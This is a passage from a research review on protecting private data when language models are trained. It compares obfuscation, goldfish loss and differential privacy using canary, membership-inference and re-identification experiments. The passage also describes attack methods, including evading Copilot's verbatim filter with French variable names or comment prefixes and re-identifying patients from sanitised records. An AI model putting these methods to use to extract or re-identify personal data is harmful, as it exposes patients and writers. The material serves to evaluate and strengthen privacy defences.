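Both leakage measures concern the drug name. For verbatim perplexity, the model receives the original record up to the drug, and the score measures how badly it predicts the name. Semantic perplexity is meant to detect whether the model has kept the content, even if it can't recall the exact wording. Higher scores mean less leakage. The two measures correlated strongly overall, at 0.84 for Qwen and 0.85 for gpt-oss. Among the leakiest settings, where verbatim perplexity was below 100, the correlations fell to 0.39 and 0.05, so neither measure can replace the other in that range.

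The capability measures also use perplexity, but for these, lower is better. One covers whole records the model has not seen, and the other covers only medications.

Perplexity is an average over tokens, which makes it hard to interpret as a risk. If a drug name has five tokens, a perplexity of 2 means the model has a 1 in 32 chance of generating it, while a perplexity of 100 means a 1 in 10 billion chance. Zhao and colleagues therefore also report the chance that the model generates the drug name after the original text, and the name's exposure. They calculated exposure by ranking each planted name against 6,300 similar unplanted names, so the maximum is 12.62 bits.

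| Method | Planted name ranked first: Qwen | Planted name ranked first: gpt-oss | Mean exposure: Qwen | Mean exposure: gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct fine-tuning | 86% | 73% | 12.22 | 10.98 |
| Removal of identifiers | 87% | 68% | 12.16 | 10.76 |
| Goldfish loss | 53% | 37% | 10.38 | 8.90 |
| Paraphrase by Qwen3.5-4B | 30% | 7% | 7.85 | 4.91 |
| Paraphrase by GPT-5.5 | 12% | 4% | 6.86 | 4.46 |
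| Privacy-aware rewriting by Qwen3.5-4B | 24% | 6% | 6.94 | 4.03 |
| Privacy-aware rewriting by GPT-5.5 | 5% | 1% | 2.21 | 1.71 |
| DP-SGD, ε = 8 | 0% | 0% | 1.74 | 1.56 |
| No fine-tuning | 0% | 0% | 1.49 | 1.39 |

### Removing identifiers left the drug exposed

Removing identifiers hardly protected the drug names. After direct fine-tuning, Qwen generated the drug 16% of the time for canaries that appeared once and 99% of the time for those that appeared 64 times. With identifiers removed, the figures were 7% and 94%. The Privacy Filter has no category for drugs, so it left the names unchanged in the training data.

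The filter would have done better on a kind of secret it is built to detect. *Adaptive Token-Weighted Differential Privacy for LLMs* (2025) describes a test with the canary "My ID is 341752", planted ten times. Without protection, the canary's exposure was close to the maximum of 19.9. Redaction and two methods of private training each lowered it substantially. Removal can therefore protect well when a developer can list the kinds of secret in the data, but that list is unlikely to include a patient's unusual treatment.

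### Goldfish loss and short secrets

*Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize! Mitigating Memorization in Generative LLMs* (Hans, Wen and colleagues, 2024) proposed goldfish loss as a way to stop models from reproducing long passages with little extra computation. The method is neither obfuscation nor differential privacy. The model receives the whole text, but the training loss ignores a fixed share of the tokens, such as one in four, so the model is never trained to predict them. When it later generates the passage, it has to guess those tokens, and one wrong guess usually makes the rest of the output diverge from the original.

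Hans and colleagues choose which tokens to ignore using a hash, a fixed calculation on the preceding 13 tokens, so training ignores the same tokens in identical passages. If the choice were random each time, the model could learn a token ignored in one copy of a passage from another copy.

Goldfish loss works well on long text. Hans and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model for 100 passes on 100 Wikipedia articles. The model memorised 84 articles word for word with the ordinary loss and none with Goldfish loss. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) confirms the effect for models of up to 8 billion parameters continuing books for 500 tokens.

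Short secrets get much less protection than long passages, as Hans and colleagues show with a simple calculation. Suppose the loss omits one token in three, and the model predicts each omitted token correctly with probability 0.95 and each of the others with probability 0.999. Omitting tokens lowers the chance of reproducing 256 tokens correctly from 77% to 1%, but for 16 tokens it lowers the chance only from 98% to 75%.

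A drug name is even shorter. If the loss ignores one token in four, as in the medical experiment, a five-token name has a 24% chance of having none of its tokens ignored. The model can also guess some of the ignored tokens, since many real drug names end in "statin". This probably explains why Qwen's chance of generating the drug levelled off at 30–40% as the number of copies rose. Further repetition helps the model learn the tokens included in the loss but does little for the ignored ones.

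Goldfish loss doesn't hide membership reliably either. One attack, which compares the model's loss on a text with how well the text compresses, identified well over 60% of the training documents while wrongly flagging only one in a thousand documents the model hadn't trained on. Hans and colleagues stress that their method comes with no guarantee.

### Paraphrase and privacy-aware rewriting

Plain paraphrasing by GPT-5.5 kept the drug name in the text but still reduced leakage considerably. The chance that the model would generate the name fell to between one in a billion and one in a thousand, depending on the number of copies. This is the best direct evidence that rewording protects a secret that stays in the record.

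The test may also overstate the protection, because its prompts used the original wording, which the model had never seen. In the record that Zhao and colleagues print in full, GPT-5.5 turned the list of medications into a long sentence, while Qwen3.5-4B kept the list and copied the entry "Velfazvastatin 250 MG Injectable Solution" exactly. Qwen's paraphrases also leaked more, which fits the finding of Shilov and colleagues that memorization depends more on shared tokens than on shared meaning. An attacker who imitated GPT-5.5's style might extract more than one who used the original record.

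Privacy-aware rewriting by GPT-5.5 came much closer to matching DP-SGD. Even when the typical canary appeared 64 times, the fine-tuned model was no more likely to generate its drug than a model with no fine-tuning. But a few canaries leaked. Among those that appeared 16 times, Qwen generated the drug from one canary 0.5% of the time, while the chance for the next most exposed canary was about one in 100 billion.

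Exposure follows the same pattern. Five of the 100 planted names ranked first on Qwen, and one did on gpt-oss. A name the model had not memorised would rank first about once in 6,301 tries, so these are very probably real leaks. On Qwen, those five names account for about three-quarters of the gap in mean exposure between this method and no fine-tuning.

Repetition gives a rewriting model more chances to make a mistake. If the model fails to remove a secret in one rewrite out of 50, a record that appears once has a 2% chance of entering training with its secret, but a record with 64 copies has a 73% chance that at least one copy keeps it. Rewriting each distinct record once and reusing the result would hold the risk at 2%, but a mistake would then leave the secret in all 64 copies.

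The choice of rewriting model matters at least as much as the instruction. With Qwen3.5-4B as the rewriter, the privacy instruction reduced the share of names ranked first from 30% to only 24% on the Qwen target model. Later versions of GPT-5 consistently protected privacy better than earlier ones. Letting the rewriter reason before it answered generally helped, but longer reasoning didn't reliably help more. Zhao and colleagues also tried summarising each record and then expanding the summary into a new record, but this didn't consistently improve privacy.

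### Private training and its cost to capability

DP-SGD was the only method that prevented measurable leakage in every group. With DP-SGD, the chance of generating a drug stayed below one in 100 billion, even when the canary appeared 64 times. This extends the evidence from Che and colleagues, who found no leakage with up to eight copies.

The privacy guarantee can't explain the result at 64 copies, because a guarantee of ε = 8 for one copy could weaken to ε = 512 for all 64 together, which would permit near-certain extraction. The protection is therefore an experimental finding, and the clipping in DP-SGD may have contributed as much as the noise. Hans and colleagues had suggested that Goldfish loss might outperform DP on text that appears many times, because DP's guarantee weakens with every copy, but in this experiment DP did better.

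The ranking on capability was almost the reverse, with direct fine-tuning best, privacy-aware rewriting close behind and DP-SGD substantially worse. Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TRAP*, found a similar loss of capability under DP when they fine-tuned models on student essays and on medical cases. DP reduced the success of membership tests to the level of an untrained model only after most of the benefit of fine-tuning was lost. Goldfish loss stayed close to unprotected training on both leakage and usefulness. Their own method penalises a model for predicting a token much better than a second model trained on different records does. It lost less capability than DP for the same reduction in leakage, but it has no formal guarantee.

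The capability result in the medical experiment probably makes rewriting look somewhat better than it is. Adding the privacy instruction improved capability in most comparisons with plain paraphrasing, which is surprising because the instruction removes information. Layout may explain part of the improvement. In the printed example, GPT-5.5's privacy-aware rewrite kept the headings and lists of the original, while its plain paraphrase did not. A model trained on records with the original layout will predict other such records better, whatever it has learned about medicine. Perplexity also doesn't measure whether the model gives correct medical answers. And 5,000 records is a small dataset for DP-SGD, which needs many examples to outweigh its noise.

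### How far the medical results generalise

The canaries were easy for privacy-aware rewriting to detect. An invented drug name is unusual by itself, so a rewriter instructed to replace rare details will probably detect it. Jane Doe's goatskin drum is harder to detect because each word is ordinary and only the combination identifies her.

Zhao and colleagues also trained each model with a single random seed. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) reports that extraction rises sharply with repetition, but that the number of copies needed for this varies considerably between models and between training runs. In Zhao's tests, when a canary appeared once, Qwen generated the drug 16% of the time after direct fine-tuning, while gpt-oss did so about once in 37,000 tries. A new seed is unlikely to erase the gap between direct fine-tuning and privacy-aware rewriting,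 but it could change the order of methods with similar scores.

The leakage figures come from the model's probabilities, not from an attack that had to find the secret. They assume an attacker who already has the patient's whole record up to the drug, and someone with only a name would probably recover less. But the team didn't try attacks adapted to the rewriting, such as prompts in the rewriter's style, so leakage after rewriting could be higher than the figures show.

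### The 2019 audit of Reddit users

Song and Shmatikov (2019), in *Auditing Data Provenance in Text-Generation Models*, wanted people to be able to check whether a company had trained a model on their writing. Their target was a small network that predicted the next word, trained on the Reddit comments of 300 users. The audit worked as follows:

1. Train ten similar models on comments by other people, so that the auditor knows whose comments each model has seen.
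2. Give each model the start of a user's sentences and record how highly it ranks the words that the user actually wrote next.
3. Train a classifier to tell from these ranks whether a user's comments were in the training data.
4. Query the target model in the same way and apply the classifier.

The ranks of rare words are the most informative, because a model ranks a rare word much higher in a sentence it has trained on. When Song and Shmatikov tested 300 users from the training data and 300 others, the audit classified all 600 correctly.

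The researchers also trained a model with DP on 5,000 users, with ε ≈ 4.1 for everything a user had written, and the audit did no better than chance. The larger number of users can't explain this, since the audit's AUC was about 0.9 on an ordinary model trained on 4,000 users. But the DP model predicted the next word correctly only 15% of the time, versus 20% for an ordinary model trained on 100 users, and it hardly ever predicted uncommon words. Some of its privacy may therefore have come from learning too little about the words that the audit relies on.

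For the obfuscation test, Song and Shmatikov translated the comments of both groups of users from English into Japanese and back, then used the translated comments as queries in the audit. They describe no retraining on translated text, so the target model was apparently trained on the original comments. The audit's classifier was also trained only on untranslated text. The translations were poor. For example, Yandex's software turned "it 's so sad" into "handling of grief".

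The numbers of users below follow from the precision and recall that they report:

| Comments used as queries | Accuracy | AUC | Training users detected, of 300 | Other users wrongly flagged, of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.00 | 1.00 | 300 | 0 |
| Translated by Google | 0.58 | 0.86 | 51 | 3 |
| Translated by Yandex | 0.50 | 0.78 | 3 | 3 |

After back-translation with Google, users from the training data still usually scored higher than outsiders. The audit's AUC, which measures this ranking without using a cut-off, was 0.86. Judged by accuracy, the audit almost failed, because accuracy depends on the score at which the classifier decides that a user was in the training data. The classifier had learned this cut-off from clean text, and translation made the model's predictions worse for everyone, so nearly all users fell below it.

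An auditor could recover much of the lost accuracy by lowering the cut-off. If both groups' scores followed bell curves of the same width, the best cut-off would classify about 78% of users correctly with Google's translations and 71% with Yandex's. The auditor could find this cut-off by translating the comments used to train the classifier.

### When the training text is paraphrased

Song and Shmatikov obfuscated the queries, but a developer would obfuscate the training text. Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026) tested this second approach in *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing*. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on paraphrases and queried it with the original texts. Their software generated three paraphrases of each passage and kept the one that best preserved the meaning while sharing few words with the original.

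With LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights, paraphrasing lowered the average AUC across five datasets from 0.66–0.69 to 0.56–0.60. Also removing names, numbers and dates lowered it to 0.52–0.55, close to chance. Removing those details without paraphrasing had a limited effect, so both the wording and the details helped reveal membership.

The average includes some weak attacks. The strongest, which compares the model's probabilities with a second model's, still reached 0.67–0.75 on the paraphrases. When the team updated all the model's weights, attacks kept an AUC of 0.7–0.8. Ertan and colleagues argue that such scores are poor evidence in a copyright case, because paraphrasing shifts them and a judge has no reliable cut-off. This uncertainty hinders someone attacking a patient's privacy less, because they can try several cut-offs and don't need to convince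 a court.

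## Average protection, exposed records and attackers who adapt

In the medical experiment by Zhao and colleagues, privacy-aware rewriting protected the typical patient about as well as DP-SGD did, but a few drug names leaked. Defenders of obfuscation can call that a success, because they usually judge a method by how well it protects people on average against a plausible attacker. Supporters of differential privacy judge a method by its most exposed record and assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, so they can call the same result a failure.

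### Ten leaks in ten thousand records

Suppose a hospital rewrites 10,000 patients' records and trains a model on them. The rewriting protects 9,990 patients perfectly but leaves the other ten fully exposed. An auditor runs a membership inference attack on these records and on 10,000 others that were not used in training. The attack identifies the ten exposed records as training data with certainty but does no better than chance on the rest.

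| Measure | This defence | Pure guessing |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.5005 | 0.5 |
| Accuracy | 50.05% | 50% |
| Training records detected, with one false alarm per thousand outsiders | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| The same, for one of the ten exposed records | 100% | 0.1% |

The ten records barely affect the first two results because they are averaged with the other 9,990. The AUC, for example, is (10 × 1 + 9,990 × 0.5) / 10,000. Many researchers now prefer the detection rate at a low rate of false alarms, because it shows whether an attacker can be confident about anyone. But the detection rate here is only 0.2%, which looks harmless too.

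Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) point out in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* that a developer can improve such figures without protecting anyone better. If the hospital added 90,000 safe records, the overall detection rate would fall from 0.2% to 0.11%, but the ten patients would be as exposed as before. Their extreme example is a "name and shame" defence, which announces whether one particular person was in the data and reveals nothing about anyone else. On a large enough dataset, this defence passes every averaged test, even though it satisfies DP only with δ = 1, which guarantees nothing.

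Averages help estimate how many people a leak would harm, which a hospital should consider when choosing between two rewriting methods. But the hospital can't use an average to promise each patient that their own record is safe.

### Five image defences under a harder test

Aerni and colleagues first measured how unevenly ordinary training exposes training data. They used 20,000 image classifiers, each trained on a random half of the 50,000 training photographs in CIFAR-10. Their attack compares a model's score on a photograph with the scores of other models that did or didn't train on it. With one false alarm per thousand, it detected 4% of training photographs overall but the most exposed one 99.9% of the time. The most exposed photographs had wrong labels, such as people labelled "truck", or showed something unusual, such as a boat on land.

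Training 20,000 models for every defence would be impractical, so the team planted 500 canaries designed to be as vulnerable as the most exposed real photographs and trained 64 models per defence. In undefended models, testing the 500 most exposed real photographs gave a detection rate of only 63%, because exposure drops quickly after the first few. Using photographs with random wrong labels as canaries brought the rate close to the 99.9%.

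They then tested five defences that have no proof, one of them in two versions, and compared them with DP-SGD. The detection rates below are all measured at one false alarm per thousand.

| Method | What it does | Random photographs, standard attack | Canaries, best attack | Model accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAMP | Randomises the model's confidence scores, among other changes | 2.1% | 28.5% | 88.0% |
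| RelaxLoss | Keeps the training loss from falling too low | 2.2% | 74.1% | 88.6% |
| SELENA | Learns from models that had not seen the photograph in question | 6.8% | 52.7% | 92.9% |
| Self-supervised learning (SimCLR) | Learns most of what it knows without labels | 5.8% | 40.6% | 88.1% |
| Self-supervised learning (MoCo) | Learns most of what it knows without labels | 2.0% | 65.0% | 88.4% |
| DFKD | Trains the final model only on synthetic images | 1.3% | 72.2% | 91.8% |
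| DP-SGD, medium accuracy | Clips gradients and adds noise | 0.7% | 2.7% | 88.3% |
| DP-SGD, high accuracy | Clips gradients and adds noise | 2.2% | 9.5% | 91.1% |
| DP-SGD, very high accuracy | Clips gradients and adds noise | 4.8% | 63.2% | 91.8% |
| No defence | | 13.4% | 100% | 94.1% |

The harder test changed the defences' ranking as well as their measured leakage. DFKD looked like the most private of the five on random photographs but leaked the second most on canaries.

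Some defences had to be tested with an attack designed for them. HAMP scrambles the confidence scores that the standard attack uses but leaves the model's predicted labels unchanged. Aerni and colleagues therefore submitted 18 shifted or mirrored copies of each photograph and recorded how many the model labelled correctly. This nearly tripled the detection rate on random photographs.

Testing SELENA required different canaries. SELENA trains many models on overlapping parts of the data, and its final model learns about each photograph only from models that were not trained on it. This protects the photograph unless the data also contains a near-copy. Models trained on a mislabelled photograph pass the wrong label on to the final model when they are queried about the near-copy. The detection rate for mislabelled photographs was 13.8% without planted duplicates, 52.7% when each had a duplicate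 that was in the training data half the time, and 99.7% when the duplicates were always present. Aerni and colleagues found real pairs of near-copies in CIFAR-10, although SELENA's developers had thought such pairs unlikely.

The researchers conclude that none of the five defences can compete with well-tuned DP-SGD. This holds for the medium and high settings, but when they pushed DP-SGD to 91.8% accuracy, it leaked more than SELENA did at 92.9%. They suspect that no method can protect the most exposed photographs at that level of accuracy, because a model has to memorise rare examples to get similar ones right.

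The DP-SGD models also had almost no formal guarantee, with an ε above 3,000 in the medium setting and above 100 million in the high setting. The experiment is therefore good evidence that clipping and noise protect exposed records in practice, but it doesn't show that the formal guarantee protected them. Developers of the five defences had missed this protection at high ε because they compared their methods only with DP-SGD models that had smaller values of ε and at most 80% accuracy, which were easy to beat on usefulness.

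### How far the lesson carries to text

The problem with averages is arithmetic, so it applies to text as much as to images. The leakage figures don't transfer, because they come from small classifiers trained with many passes over their data, and they measure membership inference, which Hayes and colleagues found to be a poor guide to extraction from language models.

Most of the five defences also work quite differently from obfuscation. DFKD is the closest, because its final model is never trained on private photographs. Earlier researchers argued that it was safe partly because the synthetic images didn't look like the originals. Its failure suggests that rewritten records shouldn't be judged safe by how different they look. But DFKD's synthetic images come with predictions from a model trained on the private data, and those predictions can carry information that isn't visible in the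 images. If a hospital deletes a patient number from every record before any training, the model can't learn the number this way.

The results for SELENA apply more directly to text obfuscation. A rewriting method may obfuscate Jane Doe's discharge letter perfectly and still fail to protect her because a colleague's email describes the same case. An auditor who plants each secret in only one document would not detect this failure.

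Zhao and colleagues' results show the same unevenness in text, though on a smaller scale. Mean exposure was low after privacy-aware rewriting by GPT-5.5, even though a few drug names leaked.

### Tests that a defence cannot fail

A test is weak evidence of privacy if it measures the same thing the defence was built to change. *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* demonstrates this with its output filter, MemFree. Each time the model picks a token, MemFree checks whether the last ten tokens appear in a stored list of sequences from the training data and, if they do, makes the model pick another token. The model can therefore never output a listed sequence, so a test that looks for exact copies of those sequences will always find none.

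The filter often changed only about one token in ten, and the model continued with the memorised passage. A misspelled word, different punctuation or "&" in place of "and" was enough to get the text past the filter. Even in models without the filter, the measured rate of memorisation as much as doubled when close matches were counted along with exact ones. The researchers caution that their cut-off for a close match may wrongly count some text as memorised and miss some real leaks.

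Users can deliberately get around such filters. With its own filter switched on, GitHub's Copilot did not complete a famous function from the video game *Quake*. But when the researchers translated the variable names into French, Copilot produced the function with French names. It also produced the function when they began each line with a comment symbol.

An auditor can make the same mistake with obfuscated training text. A model trained on back-translated records will rarely reproduce the original sentences, because they weren't in its training data. It would pass a search for exact copies even if it revealed every diagnosis in the records.

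### Matching sanitised records to people

Sharing altered records is one of the main advantages that defenders claim for obfuscation. Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025), in *A False Sense of Privacy*, tested how much someone could learn from such records with a little outside knowledge. They used patient profiles from medical licensing exams and proceeded as follows:

1. Sanitise all the profiles.
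2. Pick three facts at random from one original profile and paraphrase them, to represent what an acquaintance might know.
3. Search the sanitised profiles for each fact, and choose the profile that matches the most facts.
4. Have a language model judge how much of the original profile's information appears in the chosen one.

To measure usefulness, they had a language model answer the exam questions from the sanitised profiles.

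| Method | Information still available | Right profile found | Exam questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sanitising | 85% | 92% | 69% |
| Microsoft's Azure tool for removing identifiers | 74% | 79% | 67% |
| Sanitising and paraphrasing by GPT-4o | 67% | 70% | 67% |
| Repeated anonymising by GPT-4o | 47% | 54% | 62% |

The three facts alone would reveal about 20% of a profile, so most of the leakage came from the sanitised text. Paraphrasing by GPT-4o did only slightly better than Azure's tool. In the strongest method, GPT-4o guessed personal attributes from the text, removed the clues and tried again, but almost half of the information remained.

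The 74% counts every fact in a profile, including harmless ones. Exam questions seldom name their patients, so the Azure tool had few identifiers to remove. The figure is also an average over profiles, so some people may have been much more exposed than others. Still, the experiment shows that removing identifiers does not protect a patient from someone who knows a few ordinary facts about them.

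An attacker's success depends heavily on which facts they know. Profiles usually begin with the patient's age, sex and main complaint and end with details such as laboratory results. After repeated anonymising, the search found the right profile 39% of the time from the first three facts and 64% from the last three. The team suggests that language models are better at removing familiar kinds of information, such as age. An attacker who knew this would look for details the sanitiser tends to miss.

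On a scale where 1 is perfect privacy, the paraphrased profiles scored 0.83 on a measure based on shared words, compared with 0.33 on the measure based on meaning. Even the unaltered profiles scored 0.71 on the word-based measure, because it often failed to match the attacker's paraphrased facts to the right profile.

Xin and colleagues also generated new profiles with a model fine-tuned under DP. Even at ε = 1,024, only about 10% of the original information was available, and knowing more facts did not help the attacker. But those profiles were useless for the exam, where the model answered 42% of the questions correctly with them and 44% with no profile.

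These results concern released records, not models trained on them. Someone who can only query a model has no list of records to search and would probably learn less. A hospital that publishes or shares its altered records is exposed to the attack Xin and colleagues describe.

### Attackers who know the method

An attacker who knows how a defence alters text can train on text altered in the same way. *The Double-edged Sword of LLM-based Data Reconstruction* measures how much this helps against SanText, a method that replaces individual words under a form of DP. The attack used a classifier to identify which of ten people had written a Yelp review. Its F1 score was 95 on the original reviews. On altered reviews, it scored between 42 and 46 when trained on the originals, but between 83 and 86 when trained on altered reviews.

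Most of the apparent protection therefore came from the attacker's failure to adapt. This result is consistent with the method's guarantee, because ε adds up to several hundred over a typical review. Song and Shmatikov's audit of Reddit users had the same weakness, because its classifier had trained only on untranslated comments.

An attacker can also use a language model to try to restore the original text. In the same study, the attacker altered three similar texts, showed a language model the before and after versions, and asked it to reverse the changes in the target text. The restored texts were nearly always more fluent than the altered ones and closer in meaning to the originals. But restoration sometimes made the writers harder to identify. On the Yelp reviews altered by SanText, restoration with GPT-4o mini lowered the adapted attacker's score to between 69 and 77, presumably because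 the model's style replaced some of the writer's. The researchers recommend restoration as a final step for people who want to protect their text.

Paudel, Mandal and colleagues argue in *Sanitization or Deception?* (2026) that a rewriter protects privacy only if it makes the attacker unsure as well as wrong. They had language models rewrite invented Reddit-style conversations, then had a second model guess each writer's age, gender, income and relationship status and rate its confidence. Both the attacker's accuracy and its confidence fell when the rewriters were told to hide these attributes. Telling them to mislead the attacker lowered accuracy further, but confidence mostly stayed high.

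False clues may harm the writer, for example if an employer or advertiser acts on a wrong guess. An attacker may also be able to reverse them. Suppose a rewriter makes most men sound like women and most women sound like men. An attacker who doesn't know this might guess correctly only 10% of the time, but one who has worked out the pattern can reverse every guess and be right 90% of the time. Paudel and colleagues did not test an attacker who knew the method, so their accuracy figures can't rule this out.

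Privacy-aware rewriting also replaces true details with false ones. A false account number does Jane Doe no harm and may protect her better than a blank would, because an attacker can't tell that it is false. But a false diagnosis attached to her real name could harm her, so the rewriter should change the name too. It should also choose the replacements independently of the originals, so that nobody can use them to recover the true details.

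### Are real attackers weaker?

Defenders can reply, with some justification, that most attackers are less capable than the ones in these experiments. Aerni and colleagues assume an attacker who knows nearly all the other training data and can train dozens of similar models. Their strongest attack on self-supervised learning also needs access to the model's internal workings. Xin and colleagues found that leakage rose most steeply with the first few facts the attacker knew, so an attacker who knew only one would do considerably worse.

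But this reply doesn't explain most of the gap that Aerni and colleagues found. For RelaxLoss, SELENA and DFKD, they used the same standard attack in both tests and changed only the records they examined, yet the detection rate for DFKD rose from 1.3% to 72.2%. They also found that knowing the rest of the data gave their attacker little advantage.

The attacks designed for particular defences often required few resources. Exploiting HAMP's weakness took only the model's predicted labels, once the attacker had trained models for comparison. The Copilot attack needed a few French words, and the restoration attack needed three sample texts and access to a commercial language model. A tester can fairly assume that the attacker lacks the weights or has never seen the patient's file, if that is true of the real setting. Assuming that the attacker doesn't know which kind of software altered the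 text is much riskier, since companies advertise such software and researchers publish its code.

Aerni and colleagues accept that a defence can be trustworthy without a proof. Engineers rely on the encryption standard AES, for instance, although nobody has proved it secure. AES is the best precedent for obfuscation, but it earned its reputation because experts who knew every detail of the design spent years trying to break it. Few obfuscation methods have been tested against even one serious attack designed for them.

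### What a fair test needs

A fair test specifies the attacker clearly, including what they know about the people in the data and whether they can download the model. It also assumes the attacker fully knows the obfuscation method, so the attack should use prompts in the rewriter's style for paraphrased text and spelling correction for character noise. The test should count leaks in any wording and subtract what the attacker could have guessed from a model that never trained on the secret.

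The planted secrets should be those the method is most likely to miss, such as a goatskin drum, a nickname, a telephone number written in words, or a secret repeated in a second document. Some should appear once and others many times.

Planting secrets at random is a poor way to test a method, because it can easily miss rare failures. If a method exposes one record in a thousand, a test with 100 random secrets has less than a 10% chance of finding a leak. A 95% chance would require about 3,000 secrets. The results should also list the most exposed secrets individually, over several training runs, and not just a mean.

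Obfuscation and DP should be compared at equal usefulness. A developer who would accept obfuscation has already given up a formal guarantee, so the fair comparison is with DP-SGD, using just little enough noise to match the performance of a model trained on obfuscated text, even if the resulting ε is too large to give a meaningful guarantee. Zhao and colleagues' experiment did not include this comparison.

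Official guidance covers DP claims more fully than claims about text obfuscation. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025), published by the US standards agency NIST, is written for organisations that have to assess DP products. It gives the example of a vendor who promises that its software will make it impossible to re-identify anyone. It arranges the factors that a buyer should check in a pyramid and describes common "privacy hazards", mistakes that arise when developers put the mathematics into practice. The guidelines can help a buyer question what a stated ε covers, but vendors of paraphrasing software have no ε to state.

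Under Opinion 28/2024 of the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, a developer may call a model anonymous only if the chance of extracting personal data from it, or of obtaining such data through queries, is insignificant for each person whose data went into training. Regulators should consider all the means that someone is reasonably likely to use, and how well the developer has tested the model against current attacks. The opinion does not require DP, and a developer may argue that a particular attack is unrealistic. But showing only that the average patient is safe is not enough, because the standard applies to each person.

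## What private training fails to protect, and what it costs

The European standard applies to each person, whereas a differential privacy guarantee applies to each record. The two are equivalent only if everything sensitive about a person appears in a single record. A medical survey with one row per patient comes close to meeting this condition, but letters, emails and chat logs rarely do. A developer who trains on such text with a small ε can therefore still release a model that reveals someone's secret.

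### Text has no natural record

*What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (Brown, Lee and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem with a divorce. Alice texts Bob that she is getting divorced. Bob asks her about custody of the children, and later tells Charlie the news. Suppose a developer trains a model on these messages with differential privacy, counting each message as one record. The guarantee compares training with and without Alice's text, but both datasets contain Bob's messages, which also reveal the divorce.

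A larger unit of protection helps only partly. Under user-level DP, one record is everything one person wrote. Removing Alice's record removes all her texts but leaves Bob's. The developer could count all of Alice's conversations as her record, including the replies she received, but Bob's chat with Charlie would remain. In the Enron emails, Brown and colleagues found that an employee had sent their wife's social security number to a colleague. User-level DP protects that number only if nobody else repeats it. The wife has no record of her own because she wrote none of the emails.

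Ideally, DP would treat each secret as a single record, wherever it appears. But the developer would then have to find every mention of every secret, which DP was meant to make unnecessary. Obfuscation requires the same search, and Brown and colleagues are at least as critical of software that removes private details as they are of DP, because it recognises only a tiny part of what people consider private. They conclude that developers should train language models only on text that its authors intended for the public. This conclusion goes further than their argument requires, since they accept that user-level DP works well for text that stays with one person, such as a search history.

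Information can be private even when it appears in many people's messages. Brown and colleagues give the example of a company credit card number that more than a hundred employees know. Similarly, about 300 journalists discussed the Panama Papers among themselves for a year before publishing anything.

### How the guarantee weakens with each copy

The DP definition also covers groups of records, but less strongly. If k records contain a secret, one can remove them one at a time and apply the definition at each step. Each removal changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε, so for pure DP

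Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^(kε) × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

where D′ is the dataset without any of the k records. The group's ε is therefore k times the ε for one record. The table applies this to a random nine-digit number at ε = 2, when the attacker has one guess.

| Copies | ε for the group | Simple limit on extraction | Tighter limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 7 in a billion | 7 in a billion |
| 5 | 10 | 22 in a million | 7 in a million |
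| 7 | 14 | 0.12% | 0.011% |
| 10 | 20 | 49% | 0.35% |
| 20 | 40 | None | 73% |

The simple limit assumes that every removal has the worst possible effect. The last column instead assumes a Gaussian privacy guarantee with ε = 2 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰. Its μ is about 0.33 for one record and grows in proportion to the number of copies. Under this better accounting, the guarantee protects ten copies fairly well, but not twenty.

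The slack term δ grows even faster than ε. Vu, Igamberdiev and Habernal (2024), in *Granularity is crucial when applying differential privacy to text*, note that the δ for k records can reach k × e^((k−1)ε) times the δ for one record. One of their datasets contains customer-service chats of up to 99 sentences. Even with ε = 1 per sentence, the δ for the longest chat would be about 10⁴⁴ times the δ for one sentence. That would put it far above 1, making the guarantee meaningless. A developer who has protected only single sentences would have to train again with the chat as the unit to get useful protection for whole chats.

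Vu and colleagues trained translation models on customer chats with differential privacy, using either the sentence or the whole chat as the unit of protection. A customer's name often appears in several sentences of the same chat. With the sentence as the unit and ε = 10, a membership inference attack still correctly flagged training sentences containing about 40% of the personal details in the test. It flagged none when the unit was the whole chat.

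But grouping the 13,380 training sentences into 355 chats meant that keeping the same ε required more noise. At ε = 10, the sentence-level model scored about 35 out of 100 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation, while the chat-level models scored poorly. Because a model that has learned little has little to leak, the experiment is better evidence of how much a larger unit reduces translation quality than of how well it protects the training data.

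### VaultGemma and repeated text

*VaultGemma* shows how much the choice of privacy unit matters. To train this private model, Google cut long documents into sequences of 1,024 tokens, packed short ones together, and sampled some documents up to seven times. The guarantee of ε ≤ 2 counts each repeated sequence as a separate record. By the simple limit above, seven copies of a nine-digit number would raise an attacker's best chance of guessing it from 7 in a billion with one copy to about 1 in 800, even if the number appeared nowhere else on the web.

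Google's researchers explain in their announcement of *VaultGemma* that the model has essentially not learned a fact that occurs in only one training sequence, but can generally supply a fact that many sequences contain. They add that user-level DP would be a better choice where the data clearly divides into users.

Their test for memorisation, which detected none, drew its samples evenly from across the training data, so it probably contained little heavily repeated text.

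Diwan, Wang and Alabi, in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, looked instead at the text that the guarantee protects least. They took 14,460 passages of 100 tokens from a public extraction benchmark. Each passage occurs at least five times in the Pile, a large public training dataset, where its first 50 tokens are always followed by the same 50. They gave each model the first 50 tokens and compared the model's most likely continuation with the actual one.

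| Model | Trained with DP | Exact match | Within 10% edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma 1B | Yes | 7.6% | 12.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | No | 10.7% | 18.2% |
| Gemma 2 2B | No | 10.9% | 17.1% |
| Gemma 7B | No | 13.6% | 21.2% |

With five attempts per passage, VaultGemma's exact rate rose to 9.8%.

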